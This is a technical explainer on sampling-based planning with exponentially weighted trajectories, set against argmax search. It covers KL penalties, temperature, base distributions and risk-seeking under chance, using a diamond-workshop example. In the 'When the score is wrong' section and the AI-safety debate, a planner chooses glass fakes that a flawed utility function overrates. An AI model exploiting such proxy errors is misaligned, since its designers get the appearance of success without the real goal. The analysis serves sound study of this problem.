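# Planning by sampling future trajectories weighted by utility

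## World models, utility functions and two ways to plan

A model-based agent is a computer program that predicts the results of its possible actions and uses those predictions to choose one. Chess engines and many robots work this way. Most such agents search, meaning they compare possible plans and carry out the one whose predicted outcome scores highest. An agent can instead plan by sampling, which means drawing one possible future at random, with odds that favour high-scoring futures, and carrying out the actions in it. Control theorists had worked out much of the mathematics of this method by about 2010. Since 2022, it has also been part of a debate in AI safety about whether an agent that samples is less likely than one that searches to act on a mistake in its own scoring.

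### The parts of the agent

The agent has a world model that makes predictions, a utility function that scores them, and a planner that uses both to choose an action.

*Back on Track* (2026), a paper on improving a robot's behaviour after deployment, uses a typical world model. The model takes a compact numerical description of the current state and one action, and predicts the next state. Predicting whole camera images would take too long, because the robot plans while it moves. To look further ahead, the agent feeds each prediction back into the model with the next action. Errors accumulate along this chain because each prediction builds on the one before. Training therefore starts with single steps and works up to chains of 16, so that the model learns to handle its own errors.

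A chain of this kind describes a trajectory: one complete course of events, including the agent's actions. Some writers say "history" instead. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, a tutorial that much later work cites, writes a trajectory τ as an alternating list of states and actions, s₁, a₁, s₂, a₂ and so on up to step T. Its probability is a product:

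$$p(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T} p(a_t \mid s_t)\; p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

The first factor is the chance of starting in state s₁. Each later step contributes the chance that the agent takes that action in that state, and the chance, supplied by the world model, that the world then moves to that next state.

The utility function assigns a number to each trajectory. Levine's version adds up the rewards from every step. Many robot planners score only the trajectory's final state. *Finding Goals in the World Model*, a 2022 proposal for an agent that would adopt a human's goals, defines utility over the whole sequence of the world model's internal states, because people care about how things unfold as well as how they end.

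Even a perfect world model does not supply the utility function, which has to be specified separately. Sommer and Schilling (2026) prove a small theorem to this effect in *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models*. Many planners score a predicted state by its distance from the goal in the world model's internal coordinates. Stretching those coordinates can reverse which of two goals is nearer without changing any prediction, so two perfect world models can rank the same two goals in opposite orders.

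Real systems do not always separate the world model from the utility function. *Finding Goals in the World Model* assumes separate parts, but acknowledges that developers who train everything together as one network may get more capable agents sooner. It argues that separate parts should still need less training data. Even if a single network turns out to work better, the division is still the clearest way to see what planning involves.

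### One decision, planned twice

Suppose a designer wants an agent to make diamonds. This is a stock example in AI alignment, the field that tries to give AI systems the goals their designers intend. *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* explains that the example is useful because it tests whether anyone can give an AI a chosen goal at all, without first settling what humans value. In our version, the agent runs a workshop with a diamond press, and its utility function counts the diamonds at the end of the day. For simplicity, each plan leads to exactly one trajectory.

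An argmax planner is named after the mathematical operation of finding the input that gives the highest output. It first proposes some plans: clean the press, run it at its usual pressure, or run it at high pressure. The world model predicts a trajectory for each plan, and the utility function scores these trajectories 0, 2 and 3 respectively. The planner chooses the plan with the highest score, so it runs the press at high pressure. It will make the same choice whenever it faces the same situation.

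A sampling planner uses the same predictions and scores, but it converts the scores into weights. Each trajectory has some probability before the planner considers utility, and here all three are equally likely. The planner multiplies that probability by a weight that grows exponentially with the score, so in this example one more diamond multiplies the weight by about 2.7. It then draws one trajectory at random, with each trajectory's chance proportional to its result, and carries out its actions.

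| Plan for the day | Predicted diamonds | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean the press | 0 | 1.0 | 3.5% |
| Usual pressure | 2 | 7.4 | 26% |
| High pressure | 3 | 20.1 | 70.5% |

The two planners do the same thing on most days, but on about three days in ten the sampling planner chooses a plan that isn't the best one available.

Argmax planning is the normal practice. A survey of the field, *World Models* (2026), finds a single principle behind the various methods of planning in imagination, namely that the agent optimises over imagined trajectories. The search can be expensive. A popular method, the cross-entropy method, draws a batch of random plans, keeps the best scorers, draws a new batch from the neighbourhood of those, and repeats. In Sommer and Schilling's experiments it ran the world model 9,000 times for each decision. (Their own planner, a neural network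 that learns how to improve a plan, needed 9 runs.)

Engineers call the cross-entropy method "sampling-based" because it generates its candidates at random, but it belongs with argmax planning because it searches for the highest score. The two kinds of planner differ in their rule for the final choice. The system in *Thoughts-as-Planning* (2026), which edits a language model's chain of written reasoning, uses both rules. In both cases, it generates several candidate edits, runs each forward through a world model and scores the results. It normally takes the edit with the highest score, but when it needs to explore, it draws one at random with exponential weights.

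### When the score is wrong

So far the utility function has counted diamonds correctly. Now suppose it counts well-made glass imitations as diamonds, and the workshop also has a machine that can make twelve imitations a day. Running the machine is a fourth plan, with a score of 12. The argmax planner chooses it, and the designer gets no diamonds.

The true utility of a trajectory is how good it is by the standard the designers meant, in this case the number of real diamonds. The agent's count is a proxy, a score that stands in for true utility and matches it on some trajectories but not others. It matched exactly on the first three plans. The glass plan is an adversarial input, meaning an input that a scoring function or model gets badly wrong and that a search can find. No adversary has to plant such an input, because the planner can find it simply by searching for a high score.

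World models have adversarial inputs too. *Back on Track* warns that implausible actions take the model outside the situations it was trained on, where a search can find plans that score well because the model wrongly predicts they will work. Its remedy is to propose only actions close to what the robot's usual controller would do, which reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it.

Proxies also fail in more ordinary ways. One of Sommer and Schilling's test tasks puts the agent in one of two rooms joined by a doorway and the goal in the other. A spot just across the wall from the goal is close to it in a straight line, but the agent has to go a long way around through the doorway to get there. On the longer version of the task, the cross-entropy method reached the goal in 13% of trials when it scored plans by distance in the world model's coordinates. Changing only the score, to a learned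 estimate of the remaining journey, raised this to 73%. With a second world model, the figures were 52% and 49%, so the proxy cannot have been the only obstacle there.

The general form of this worry is Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart: when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. This happens because the agent uses the measure to select plans. If a utility function badly overrates one plan in every thousand, an agent that picks plans at random will choose an overrated one about once in a thousand decisions. An agent that compares ten thousand random plans for each decision will find about ten overrated ones among them, and if the errors are big enough to beat every accurate score, it will choose one of them every time. Plans that the function underrates do much less damage, since the agent passes them over.

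If all four plans are equally likely before weighting, the sampling planner does hardly any better with the glass, drawing the glass plan more than 99.9% of the time. If the glass plan instead has a prior probability of one in a million, the planner draws it less than 2% of the time. With that same prior, the figure rises to 98% if the machine can make twenty imitations a day instead of twelve. How often the planner draws a bad trajectory depends on how improbable the trajectory is beforehand, relative to how much the utility function overrates it.

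### Measuring how far a planner has moved

To compare planners, it helps to have a number for how far each one's choices depart from the probabilities that held before utility came in. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a starting distribution Q and a new distribution P, it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\log\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average of log(P(x)/Q(x)) over outcomes x, with each outcome weighted by its probability under P. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat.

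If the workshop initially makes real diamonds with probability 0.99 and glass with probability 0.01, and a planner shifts this to an even chance of each, the divergence is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.99) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.01), or about 1.61 nats. A planner that always made glass would have a divergence of log(100), or about 4.61 nats. The measure is not symmetric, so starting from even chances and moving to 99 to 1 gives a divergence of only about 0.64 nats. If Q gives an outcome zero probability, the divergence is infinite for any P that allows it.

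In the three-plan example from the table, the sampling planner's distribution diverges from equal chances by 0.38 nats and the argmax planner's by 1.10. Levine uses the same measure to state the goal of a sampling planner, which is to produce trajectories whose distribution diverges as little as possible from the utility-weighted one. A perfect sampler brings this divergence to zero.

### Where the subject comes from

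Planning by sampling has two separate literatures behind it, and they wanted different things from it.

The older approach comes from control theory and probabilistic inference. Engineers had long treated choosing an action and estimating an unknown quantity as different kinds of problem. Between about 2008 and 2012, several researchers, including Emanuel Todorov, Marc Toussaint, Brian Ziebart and Hilbert Kappen, showed under various names that the first can be rewritten as the second. One assumes that the task goes well and then infers which actions the agent probably took, much as a doctor reasons back from a symptom to an illness. Levine's tutorial brought this work together, and *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (2020) treats the tutorial as the key reference for the approach. Levine lists practical benefits: ready-made inference algorithms, a natural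 way for an agent to explore, and better methods for working out a person's goals from their behaviour. He does not list protection from a faulty utility function, although he hopes the approach might one day make reward design more systematic.

In 2022 and 2023, people argued about that protection on LessWrong, an online forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk. They disagreed about whether a planner that searches for the highest-scoring plan in effect exploits errors in its own utility function, or whether an agent that draws its plans from a learned distribution of sensible ones would seldom come across those errors.

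The workshop example is too simple to settle several questions. It doesn't show what exponential weighting does when a good trajectory owes as much to luck as to the agent's choices, or whether a program can draw the samples without first scoring every possible future. Diffusion models, the technology behind many image generators, can produce whole trajectories from random noise, but it is unclear whether their plans stay realistic under a strong pull towards high scores. The protection could also hold for errors in the utility function and fail for errors in the world model, or the other way round. If nobody can write down the true utility, another open question is whether an agent could safely aim instead at empowerment, a measure of how much control it has over its own future.

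## Weighting trajectories by exponentiated utility

In the three-plan workshop table, every plan was equally probable before utility counted for anything. Usually the starting probabilities differ, and the sampling planner draws from the weighted distribution:

$$p^*(h) = \frac{p_0(h)\,\exp(U(h)/T)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{h'} p_0(h')\,\exp(U(h')/T)$$

Here h is a trajectory, or history, and U(h) is its utility. The base distribution p₀ gives the probability of each trajectory before the agent considers utility. The temperature T is a positive number in the same units as utility, and exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The sum Z runs over every trajectory h′, and dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to one. T gets its name from physics, where the same formula describes the states of a gas at a fixed temperature.

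Suppose the workshop normally does nothing on 90% of days, makes diamonds on 9.9% and makes glass fakes on 0.1%. The utility function still counts glass as diamond, so it scores these trajectories 0, 5 and 12. At a temperature of 2, the planner multiplies 0.9 by e⁰, 0.099 by e^2.5 and 0.001 by e⁶, which gives 0.9, 1.206 and 0.403. Dividing each result by their sum, Z = 2.509, gives chances of about 36% for doing nothing, 48% for diamonds and 16% for fakes.

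Z cancels out when one compares two trajectories:

$$\frac{p^*(h)}{p^*(h')} = \frac{p_0(h)}{p_0(h')}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{U(h)-U(h')}{T}\right)$$

Diamonds start out 99 times as probable as fakes. The fakes score 7 points more, which at T = 2 multiplies their relative odds by e^3.5, or about 33. After weighting, diamonds are still about three times as probable as fakes.

### The trade-off behind the formula

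The weighted distribution is the solution to an optimisation problem. Take any distribution q over trajectories, credit it with its average utility, and charge it for its distance from the base:

$$J(q) = \mathbb{E}_q[U] - T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0)$$

E_q[U] is the average utility of trajectories drawn from q, and T is the price of each nat of KL divergence. To find the best q, first write both terms as a single sum:

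$$J(q) = \sum_h q(h)\left[U(h) - T\log\frac{q(h)}{p_0(h)}\right]$$

U(h) equals T log exp(U(h)/T), so it can move inside the logarithm:

$$J(q) = -T\sum_h q(h)\,\log\frac{q(h)}{p_0(h)\exp(U(h)/T)}$$

By the definition of p*, the denominator is Z times p*(h). Z is the same for every trajectory and q sums to one, so log Z comes out of the sum as a constant:

$$J(q) = T\log Z - T\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p^*)$$

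The divergence is zero when q = p* and positive otherwise, so no other distribution does as well as p*, and the maximum is

$$T\log Z = T\log \mathbb{E}_{p_0}[\exp(U/T)]$$

*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) states that any other q falls short of the maximum by exactly T times its divergence from p*.

In the workshop at T = 2, a planner that always made diamonds would average 5 points, with a penalty of 2 × log(1/0.099), or 4.63, for moving so far from the base distribution. Its net score would be 0.37. Always making fakes would average 12 points with a penalty of 13.82, for a net score of −1.82. Keeping to the base distribution averages 0.51 points with no penalty. The weighted distribution averages 4.33 points with a penalty of 2.49, so its net score is 1.84, or 2 log 2.509, the highest of the four.

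Equivalently, among all distributions with an average score of 4.33, the weighted distribution at T = 2 is closest to the base, about 1.25 nats away.

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) derives the formula for decision-makers with limited resources. In their account, an agent begins with habits p₀, and the KL term measures the effort of working out something better. The maximum, T log Z, is then a certainty equivalent, the guaranteed utility the agent would accept in place of the whole decision, including the effort.

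The same mathematics is now common in language-model training, where the trajectory is a whole text and the base distribution is the model before reinforcement learning (training by reward). *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) carries out the derivation for these complete trajectories. *GIFT* (2026) uses p* to describe where a standard stage of reinforcement learning converges. These papers write T as β, λ or τ, whereas Ortega and Braun use β for 1/T.

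### From high temperature to low

At a lower temperature, each nat of divergence from the base distribution carries a smaller penalty, so the planner moves further from that distribution. The table shows the workshop example from one temperature extreme to the other.

| Temperature | Do nothing | Diamonds | Fakes | Average score | KL from base (nats) | T log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 90% | 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
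| 5 | 76% | 23% | 1% | 1.25 | 0.08 | 0.83 |
| 2 | 36% | 48% | 16% | 4.33 | 1.25 | 1.84 |
| 1 | 0.5% | 8% | 91% | 11.36 | 6.18 | 5.18 |
| Near zero | 0% | 0% | 100% | 12 | 6.91 | 12 |

As T grows without limit, U/T shrinks to zero, every weight approaches 1, and the planner samples from the base distribution. As T approaches zero, the trajectory with the highest utility outweighs all the others together, however improbable it is under the base distribution, and sampling turns into argmax planning. But a trajectory with a base probability of zero is never sampled, whatever its utility.

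Diamonds are the most probable outcome only for temperatures between about 1.5 and 2.3. Above that range the workshop is most likely to stand idle, and below it fakes are the most probable outcome. The probability of diamonds never exceeds 49%. Lowering the temperature gives utility more influence, which first shifts probability from idleness to diamonds and then from diamonds to fakes, because fakes have even higher utility.

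If several trajectories tie for the top score, the low-temperature limit keeps all of them, in the same proportions as in the base distribution. Ties are common when a language model earns 1 for a valid answer and 0 for an invalid one. The ideal limit is then the original model with its invalid answers filtered out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) predicts that training at a low temperature will often fail to reach this limit. The network usually can't represent the filtered distribution, but it can easily learn to repeat one valid answer, so training tends towards that instead.

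*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) seems to contradict this. It proves that if the base gives every action some probability, the optimal distribution does too, and concludes that a KL penalty prevents such a collapse. The proof is sound for the exact optimum but does not cover a network that only approximates it.

### Choosing the base distribution

Most of the workshop's behaviour at T = 2 depends on the 0.1% that the base assigns to fakes, so the source of that number matters.

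The simplest choice is to treat all trajectories as equally probable. A commenter described an agent that does this, ThermodynamicBot, in a LessWrong thread about whether utility functions must withstand adversarial inputs. It has a detailed world model and draws a trajectory h with probability proportional to exp(U(h)/T), for some small T. For simplicity, it acts once per episode. Because the formula has no p₀, improbable trajectories get no less weight than probable ones with the same utility. In the workshop at T = 2, the fakes get about 97% of the probability, diamonds 3% and doing nothing 0.2%.

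What "equally probable" means also depends on how trajectories are counted. If the workshop's day is described in finer detail, there might be a thousand distinct trajectories: 900 ways of doing nothing, 99 ways of making diamonds and one way of making fakes. A uniform distribution over these thousand gives the original 90%, 9.9% and 0.1%, and the probability of fakes after weighting falls from 97% to 16%. A uniform base is therefore a substantive assumption about which differences between trajectories are worth counting.

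Levine makes only the agent's actions uniform and takes the probabilities of everything else from the world model. The ThermodynamicBot commenter later suggested the same. The resulting distribution is uniform over the trajectories that the world model allows if each sequence of actions leads to exactly one trajectory, but not if chance affects the outcome.

Human behaviour is a more informative base. If the people who used to run the workshop almost never made fakes, a model trained to imitate them will rarely propose fakes either. Language models start from such a base because they learn to predict text that people have written. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats such a model as a prior (a belief held before seeing the evidence), exp(U/T) as the evidence, and the weighted distribution as the updated belief.

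An imitation can be too narrow to be useful, though. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) tested this by fixing an imitated controller's average actions, which achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and varying only the spread around them. As the spread shrank towards zero, the KL penalty and the training updates became extremely large, and learning slowed or failed. When the imitation gives almost no probability to unfamiliar actions, the KL penalty for taking them is heavy whether they are good or bad.

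The agent could also use a prediction of its own behaviour as its base. *Abstraction in decision-makers with limited information processing capabilities* (2013) shows that the single base that serves an agent best across many situations is its own average behaviour, which is the average of the weighted distributions it ends up with in those situations. Those distributions also depend on the base, so the agent has to find a base and a set of choices that agree. The average KL cost is then the mutual information between the agent's observations and its actions, which measures how much its actions depend on what it has observed.

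Self-prediction works quite differently if the agent keeps revising it for the same situation, because its original habits count for less each time. Suppose the workshop planner begins at T = 5, where fakes get 1%. It now expects to act according to this weighted distribution, so it takes the distribution as its new base and weights it again. Each round multiplies by another factor of exp(U/5). After five rounds the total weight is exp(U), the same as if the planner had used T = 1 from the start, and fakes get 91%. *Bounded rational decision-making from elementary computations that reduce uncertainty* (2019) describes the weighted distributions at successively lower temperatures as steps in a single process of deciding. An agent that revises its self-prediction in this way takes another of these steps each time.

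### Softmax and maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

Two common methods in reinforcement learning also use exponentials of utility and are easy to confuse with trajectory weighting. One is a softmax over action values, which gives each available action a probability proportional to exp(Q/T), where the action's value Q is the total utility the agent can expect after taking it. The usual definition of Q assumes that the agent will act as well as possible from then on.

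The workshop's decision can be split into two steps, first whether to start the machines, which has a base probability of 0.1, and then what to make. The usual value of starting the machines is 12, the most points it could lead to. Using a softmax over these values at T = 2 with the same base, the planner starts the machines 98% of the time. But once they are running, it makes fakes only a quarter of the time, so the value of 12 was based on a choice the planner usually doesn't make. Overall, it makes fakes on about 25% of days. A planner that weights whole trajectories starts the machines on 64% of days and makes fakes on 16%.

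The two methods agree if the value of starting the machines is instead its certainty equivalent, T log E[exp(U/T)], taken over the trajectories that follow. This is 5.56, a little above those trajectories' average score of 5.07 under the base and far below 12. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) explains that this works because the certainty equivalent of the later steps serves as the utility at each step of a decision. Levine's version of this quantity, the soft value function, lets an agent choose one action at a time and still produce the right distribution over whole trajectories, provided the environment is deterministic.

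Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning trains a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The policy earns credit for its expected reward and for its entropy, a measure of how random its choices are. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* includes a short identity that connects this to the KL penalty. For a policy π and a base policy π₀,

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = H(\pi) + \sum_a \pi(a)\log \pi_0(a)$$

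where H(π) is the entropy. If the base is uniform, the last term is a constant and only the entropy matters. Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning is therefore the special case in which every action starts out equally probable. It also holds the probabilities of chance events fixed, which sampling from the weighted distribution doesn't do. With any other base, the last term charges the policy for improbable actions. *Distilling a Hierarchical Policy for Planning and Control* (2020) gives a case familiar to engineers: if the base and the policy are both bell curves of the same width, the KL penalty becomes a quadratic charge for effort.

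Levine points out that assuming a uniform base loses no generality, because one can add the logarithm of any other base to the reward. But the adjusted reward gives the right probabilities only at the temperature used to compute it. At T = 2, the workshop's adjusted scores are U + 2 log p₀, or −0.21 for doing nothing, 0.37 for diamonds and −1.82 for fakes. A softmax on these at T = 2 gives the same 36%, 48% and 16% as the original formula. If the temperature is then lowered to 1 without recomputing the scores, the fakes get 7% instead of the original formula's 91%, because the lower temperature strengthens the base along with the utility.

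### Why the weights are exponential

The exponential comes from choosing KL divergence as the penalty, so a reason for choosing KL is also a reason for the exponential. Ortega and Braun assume that the penalty for narrowing down the possibilities depends only on the probability of what remains, is larger for rarer events, and adds up over successive steps. In the workshop, the machines start with probability 0.1, and once started they make diamonds with probability 0.99. The penalties for these two steps must add up to the penalty for going straight to diamonds, which has probability 0.099. Only a logarithm turns products of probabilities into sums, so the penalty has to be −T log p. Averaging the extra penalty of moving from p₀ to a new distribution gives the KL term.

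They also give a physical example, in which a molecule moves freely in a box until a piston pushes it into a fraction p of the volume. At constant temperature, the work this takes is proportional to −log p. *An axiomatic formalization of bounded rationality based on a utility-information equivalence* (2010) had reached the same exponential form by assuming a fixed rate of exchange between utility and information. These arguments are persuasive if thinking really requires something like this work from an agent, but they don't establish that a designer worried about a faulty utility function should want the same penalty.

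The exponential is also convenient because it turns sums into products. Utility often adds up over time steps, so each step contributes its own factor to the weight, just as it does to the trajectory's probability. Similarly, if an agent runs two unrelated workshops and its utility is the sum of their scores, the formula splits into a separate distribution for each, and what happens in one doesn't affect the choice in the other.

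Exponential weighting also gives the same result as Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on evidence, in one case. If T is 1 and U(h) is the log probability of an observation under hypothesis h, the weighted distribution is exactly the Bayesian posterior. Levine treats planning as inference of this kind, where the observation is an imagined success signal that occurs with probability exp(reward).

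Other penalties lead to other weights, and the difference can be large. Swap the two distributions, so that the charge is T times the divergence of p₀ from q. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), a paper on how training makes language models repeat one strategy, shows that the best distribution then has this form:

$$q(h) = \frac{T\,p_0(h)}{\lambda - U(h)}$$

Here λ is a number just above the highest score, set so that the probabilities add up to one. In the workshop at T = 2, this formula gives the fakes a probability of 82%, while the exponential formula gives them 16%. Making fakes a thousand times rarer in the base, at one in a million, barely changes the 82% but cuts the 16% to about 0.02%. The swapped divergence penalizes the planner for giving too little probability to trajectories that are likely under the base, but hardly penalizes it for putting a lot of probability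 on rare ones. How much the base restrains the planner therefore depends on the direction of the divergence.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the exponential in another way, by dividing each outcome's reward by the outcome's current probability. This pushes a policy towards producing outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Without a KL penalty to keep it near its base, the workshop would produce diamonds on 29% of days and fakes on 71%.

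### Changing the scale of utility

Adding the same amount to every trajectory's score doesn't change the trajectories' probabilities, because it multiplies every weight by the same factor, which cancels when the planner divides by Z. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) uses this fact to justify treating exp(reward) as a probability in the inference interpretation. Exp(reward) is a valid probability only if no reward is above zero, and bounded rewards can always be shifted down to meet that condition.

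Multiplying every score by a constant does change the probabilities. Doubling the utilities has the same effect as halving the temperature, so a workshop that awards 10 points for the diamonds and 24 for the fakes at T = 2 behaves like the original at T = 1. At T = 2, this doubling raises the probability of the fakes from 16% to 91%. A temperature therefore means little without the units of utility. An argmax planner picks the same plan whether the scores are in points or in thousands of points.

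Any other change that keeps the scores in the same order also doesn't affect an argmax planner's choice. Taking the square root of each score gives 0, 2.24 and 3.46, and the argmax planner still chooses the fakes. But at T = 1, the sampling planner's chance of making fakes drops from 91% to 2%, because its odds depend on the gaps between scores. Someone who writes a utility function for a sampling planner has to get those gaps right as well as the ranking.

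## Chance events and the agent's own choices

So far, each plan in the workshop has led to one known result. Now suppose the agent can either cut one small diamond, for a guaranteed utility of 1, or spend the day splitting a boulder that has a 1% chance of holding ten diamonds and otherwise holds none. Splitting the boulder has an expected utility, or probability-weighted average, of 0.1. This time the utility function and the world model are both exactly right, yet a planner that weights whole trajectories will split the boulder almost every day.

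### Why trajectory weighting favours gambles

A trajectory now consists of an action a, which the agent chooses, and an outcome o, which chance supplies. The weighted distribution multiplies the probability of the whole pair by exp(U/T). Adding up over outcomes gives the probability of each action:

$$p^*(a) \;\propto\; p_0(a)\sum_o p(o \mid a)\,\exp(U(a,o)/T) \;=\; p_0(a)\,\mathbb{E}[\exp(U/T) \mid a]$$

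With equal base probabilities for the two actions and T = 1, the numbers are:

| Trajectory | Base probability | Weight | Chance of being drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cut one diamond | 50% | 2.7 | 1.2% |
| Split the boulder, find ten | 0.5% | 22,026 | 98.3% |
| Split the boulder, find none | 49.5% | 1 | 0.4% |

The planner splits the boulder about 98.8% of the time. Nearly all the boulder trajectories it draws end with ten diamonds, but the agent can carry out only the actions in a trajectory, and the real boulder is empty 99 times in 100. The agent therefore gets an average utility of 0.11, compared with 9.85 under the weighted distribution and 0.55 if it chose between the two actions by tossing a coin.

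Losses hardly affect this planner's choices. If an empty boulder meant losing 1,000 points instead of nothing, the weight of that outcome would fall from 1 to nearly zero, but the planner would still choose the boulder 98.8% of the time. Levine calls such behaviour risk-seeking and warns that one very good outcome can outweigh terrible outcomes that are likely.

Changing the temperature T doesn't help, since the planner cuts the diamond at most 54% of the time at any T. As T approaches zero, the planner becomes certain to choose the action with the best possible outcome, however improbable that outcome is. An argmax planner that scores actions by expected utility would cut the diamond, so the low-temperature limit matches expected-utility planning only when outcomes don't depend on chance. Raising T reduces the extra weight given to futures with ten diamonds, but it also reduces the extra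 weight given to futures with one.

The certainty equivalent, T log E[exp(U/T)], shows how much the planner overvalues a gamble. Expanding it in powers of 1/T gives

$$T\log \mathbb{E}[\exp(U/T)] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}[U] + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(U)}{2T}$$

where Var(U) is the variance, the average squared distance of utility from its mean. The planner therefore adds a bonus for unpredictability, and the bonus grows as the temperature falls. The formula is exact when utility follows a bell curve: at T = 1, an action with mean 5 and variance 4 counts for as much as a sure 7.

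For other distributions, the approximation is accurate only if utility varies little compared with T. The boulder example at T = 1 is far from meeting this condition. Its utility has variance 0.99, so the approximation gives 0.595, but the exact value is 5.40. Anyone using the approximation would conclude that the planner usually cuts the diamond.

### Reweighting only the actions

The weighted distribution maximises average utility minus T times the KL divergence from the base. When chance is involved, that divergence has two parts:

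$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q \,\|\, p_0) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(a) \,\|\, p_0(a)) + \mathbb{E}_{q(a)}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q(o \mid a) \,\|\, p(o \mid a))\big]$$

The first part is the penalty for changing which actions the agent takes, and the second is the penalty for changing what happens afterwards. Making the ten diamonds certain would incur a penalty of log 100, or about 4.61 nats, so at T = 1 the net gain is 10 − 4.61 = 5.39 points. This accounts for almost all of the boulder's certainty equivalent, even though planning cannot change what is inside the boulder.

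Levine identifies the same problem. He reviews control as inference, an approach that assumes that the agent succeeds. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* points out that the approach then infers the agent's future observations as well as its actions. Its explanation of success therefore includes good luck as well as the agent's choices.

Levine's remedy is to hold the world's dynamics fixed, so that q(o|a) has to equal p(o|a). The second part of the divergence is then zero, and the best distribution over actions is

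$$\pi(a) \;\propto\; p_0(a)\,\exp(\mathbb{E}[U \mid a]/T)$$

The planner now averages utility over the chance outcomes before taking the exponential. At T = 1, the boulder's weight is e^0.1, or 1.11, and the diamond's is 2.72, so the planner splits the boulder about 29% of the time. Lowering the temperature now helps, reducing this to about 0.01% at T = 0.1.

Over several steps, the same idea gives the soft Bellman equations, named after Richard Bellman, who developed the method of solving a long decision problem backwards from its end. With a base policy p₀ and a temperature T, they are

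$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p(\cdot \mid s,a)}[V(s')]$$

$$V(s) = T\log\sum_a p_0(a \mid s)\,\exp(Q(s,a)/T)$$

$$\pi(a \mid s) = p_0(a \mid s)\,\exp\big((Q(s,a)-V(s))/T\big)$$

Here r(s,a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and s′ is the next state. Q is the value of an action and V is the value of a state. The planner sets V to zero after the last step and works backwards, averaging over what the world might do and taking a soft maximum over what the agent might do. (Levine sets T to 1 and leaves out the uniform base.)

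Weighting whole trajectories changes only the first equation, where T log E[exp(V(s′)/T)] replaces the plain average. The error then spreads to earlier decisions. At T = 1, the choice between diamond and boulder is worth 0.65 under the soft Bellman equations but 4.72 under the optimistic version. One step earlier, the optimistic planner would therefore favour reaching this choice over a sure 4.

With this fix, the planner can no longer draw one trajectory and carry out its actions. It first has to estimate each action's average over chance, which usually means running the world model several times per action. Levine admits that the fix departs from straightforward probabilistic inference. He justifies it as an approximation that finds, among all distributions that leave the world's dynamics unchanged, the one with the smallest KL divergence from the weighted distribution.

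### Experiments in random environments

Much of the experimental evidence comes from agents that learn from a fixed record of past behaviour. One popular design trains a network to predict the next action in the record from the situation and the return, which is the total reward collected over the rest of the trajectory. The agent then acts by giving the network a high return as input and taking the actions it predicts. The best-known example is Decision Transformer (2021), which uses the same kind of network as a language model.

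Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derive what such an agent learns from unlimited data:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \beta(a \mid s)\,\frac{P(g \mid s,a)}{P(g \mid s)}$$

β is the behaviour in the records and g is the requested return. This is trajectory weighting with a cruder weight, 1 for trajectories that earned exactly g and 0 for all others. Asked for a return of 10, the workshop agent would split the boulder every time. Asked for 1, it would cut the diamond every time, so a lot depends on the request. The usual practice, according to *Beyond Autoregressive RTG* (2026), is to ask for more than the theoretical maximum.

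Sometimes an agent won't reliably choose the best action, whatever return it is asked for. In an example adapted from Brandfonbrener and colleagues, one slot machine pays out 90% of the time and another pays out 10% of the time, but the people in the records chose the better machine on only one play in ten. Each machine then accounts for half of the recorded wins, so an agent asked to win picks the better machine only half the time. Asking for a different return doesn't help, because the only other outcome is a loss. Brandfonbrener and colleagues also prove that return conditioning can find the best policy when the world is deterministic, provided the records contain trajectories with the right return. The guarantee weakens in proportion to how often the world departs from its usual response.

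Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, built three random environments to test Decision Transformer. In the simplest, one action always gives a reward of 1 and the other two lose on average. One of those two gives 1 half the time but averages −2.5. The training data was 100,000 steps of random play. Even with the most favourable target return, Decision Transformer averaged −0.02, while conservative Q-learning, an established method that estimates each action's value by averaging over chance outcomes, scored a perfect 1.0.

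The second environment was a simplified version of the sliding-tile game 2048, where making a 128 tile earned a reward of 1. Decision Transformer scored 0.57 and conservative Q-learning 0.70. Increasing the data from 5% of the records to all five million steps did not improve return conditioning, as expected if the fault lies in the weighting. The third environment was Connect Four against an opponent with a 20% chance of neglecting the rightmost column. The evidence is less clear here, because the paper lists a Decision Transformer score of 0.8 in its results table but states in the text that the score could not exceed 0.2.

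Paster and colleagues' own method, ESPER, sorts the recorded trajectories into clusters. To keep luck out of the clusters, it trains them so that knowing a trajectory's cluster doesn't help a second network predict the world's next state. It then replaces each trajectory's return with its cluster's average return, and the agent aims for a high average instead of a high individual return. ESPER scored 1.0 on the gambles, 0.81 on 2048 and 0.99 on Connect Four. It needs a reasonably accurate model of the world, and its training is sensitive to its settings.

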